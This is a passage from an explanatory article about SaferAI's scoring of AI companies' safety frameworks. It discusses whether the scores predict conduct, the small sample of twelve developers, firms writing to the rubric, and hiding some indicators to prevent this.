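Even if every model test matched SaferAI's ranking, the frameworks might not be the reason. A company with more money and more safety researchers can both write a better framework and build better safeguards. Differences in capability also complicate the comparison, because a stronger model may recognise a hidden instruction more easily but do more damage when it misses one. Model tests also provide little evidence about most of what SaferAI scores, such as who can stop a release.

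### A fairer test of prediction

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by checking individual promises. The researcher would fix the scores on a set date and list every promise in the twelve frameworks that an outsider could check, such as publishing test results with each new model. A year later, people who hadn't seen the scores would record which promises each company had kept. Comparing promises of the same kind would reduce the effect of company size, since a company that released no models would have had no chance to break a promise about releases.

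A company that promises only easy things can keep all its promises, so the researcher would have to report how demanding the promises were as well as the share that were kept.

Twelve developers is also a very small sample. A correlation between scores and conduct would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Pooling several years would help somewhat, but the same companies would appear each year, so their results wouldn't be independent.

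### Writing to the rubric

The scores may also become worse predictors once developers start to care about them. SaferAI publishes its checklists and suggestions for how each company could improve on each indicator. Stelling and colleagues hope that companies will respond, but they acknowledge that some may make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation.

A company can gain some points with little effort. A sentence that barely acknowledges an indicator earns 10% instead of zero, which adds 0.15 points at average weight. Twenty such sentences, each on a different indicator, would add about three points, as much as G42's lead over Meta. Larger gains are harder to get by wording alone, because higher scores require detail and firm commitments, which can have consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a sentence that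 a company wrote to please a rater could later be the basis for a penalty.

Writing a framework to score well on the rubric can therefore do some good. A company that adds an audit clause to gain two points has still promised an audit, and its staff can cite the clause when a deadline gets tight. The clause has no effect only if nobody checks that the company follows it, as when a government shortens the legal deadline for issuing licences but applicants wait as long as before.

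Recent changes to safety frameworks suggest that the largest developers aren't trying very hard to raise their scores. xAI replaced "would" with "may", Google DeepMind removed its named councils, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The first two changes lowered the companies' SaferAI scores, and a scorer would probably mark Anthropic down on the indicator for halting development. Smaller companies may have more to gain from a good rating, and G42 had direct help from the rater.

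Test designers often deal with this problem by keeping some questions secret. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks so that developers can't prepare for the whole test. SaferAI could score a few unpublished indicators and see whether companies improve only on the public ones. That would make the index less transparent, since readers couldn't check the hidden scores until SaferAI released them. SaferAI could instead keep every indicator public and cap the score for a written promise at, say, 50% until the company publishes evidence that it has carried out the promise. The index would then no longer measure documents alone, and companies that publish more would regain the advantage that SaferAI wanted to remove.
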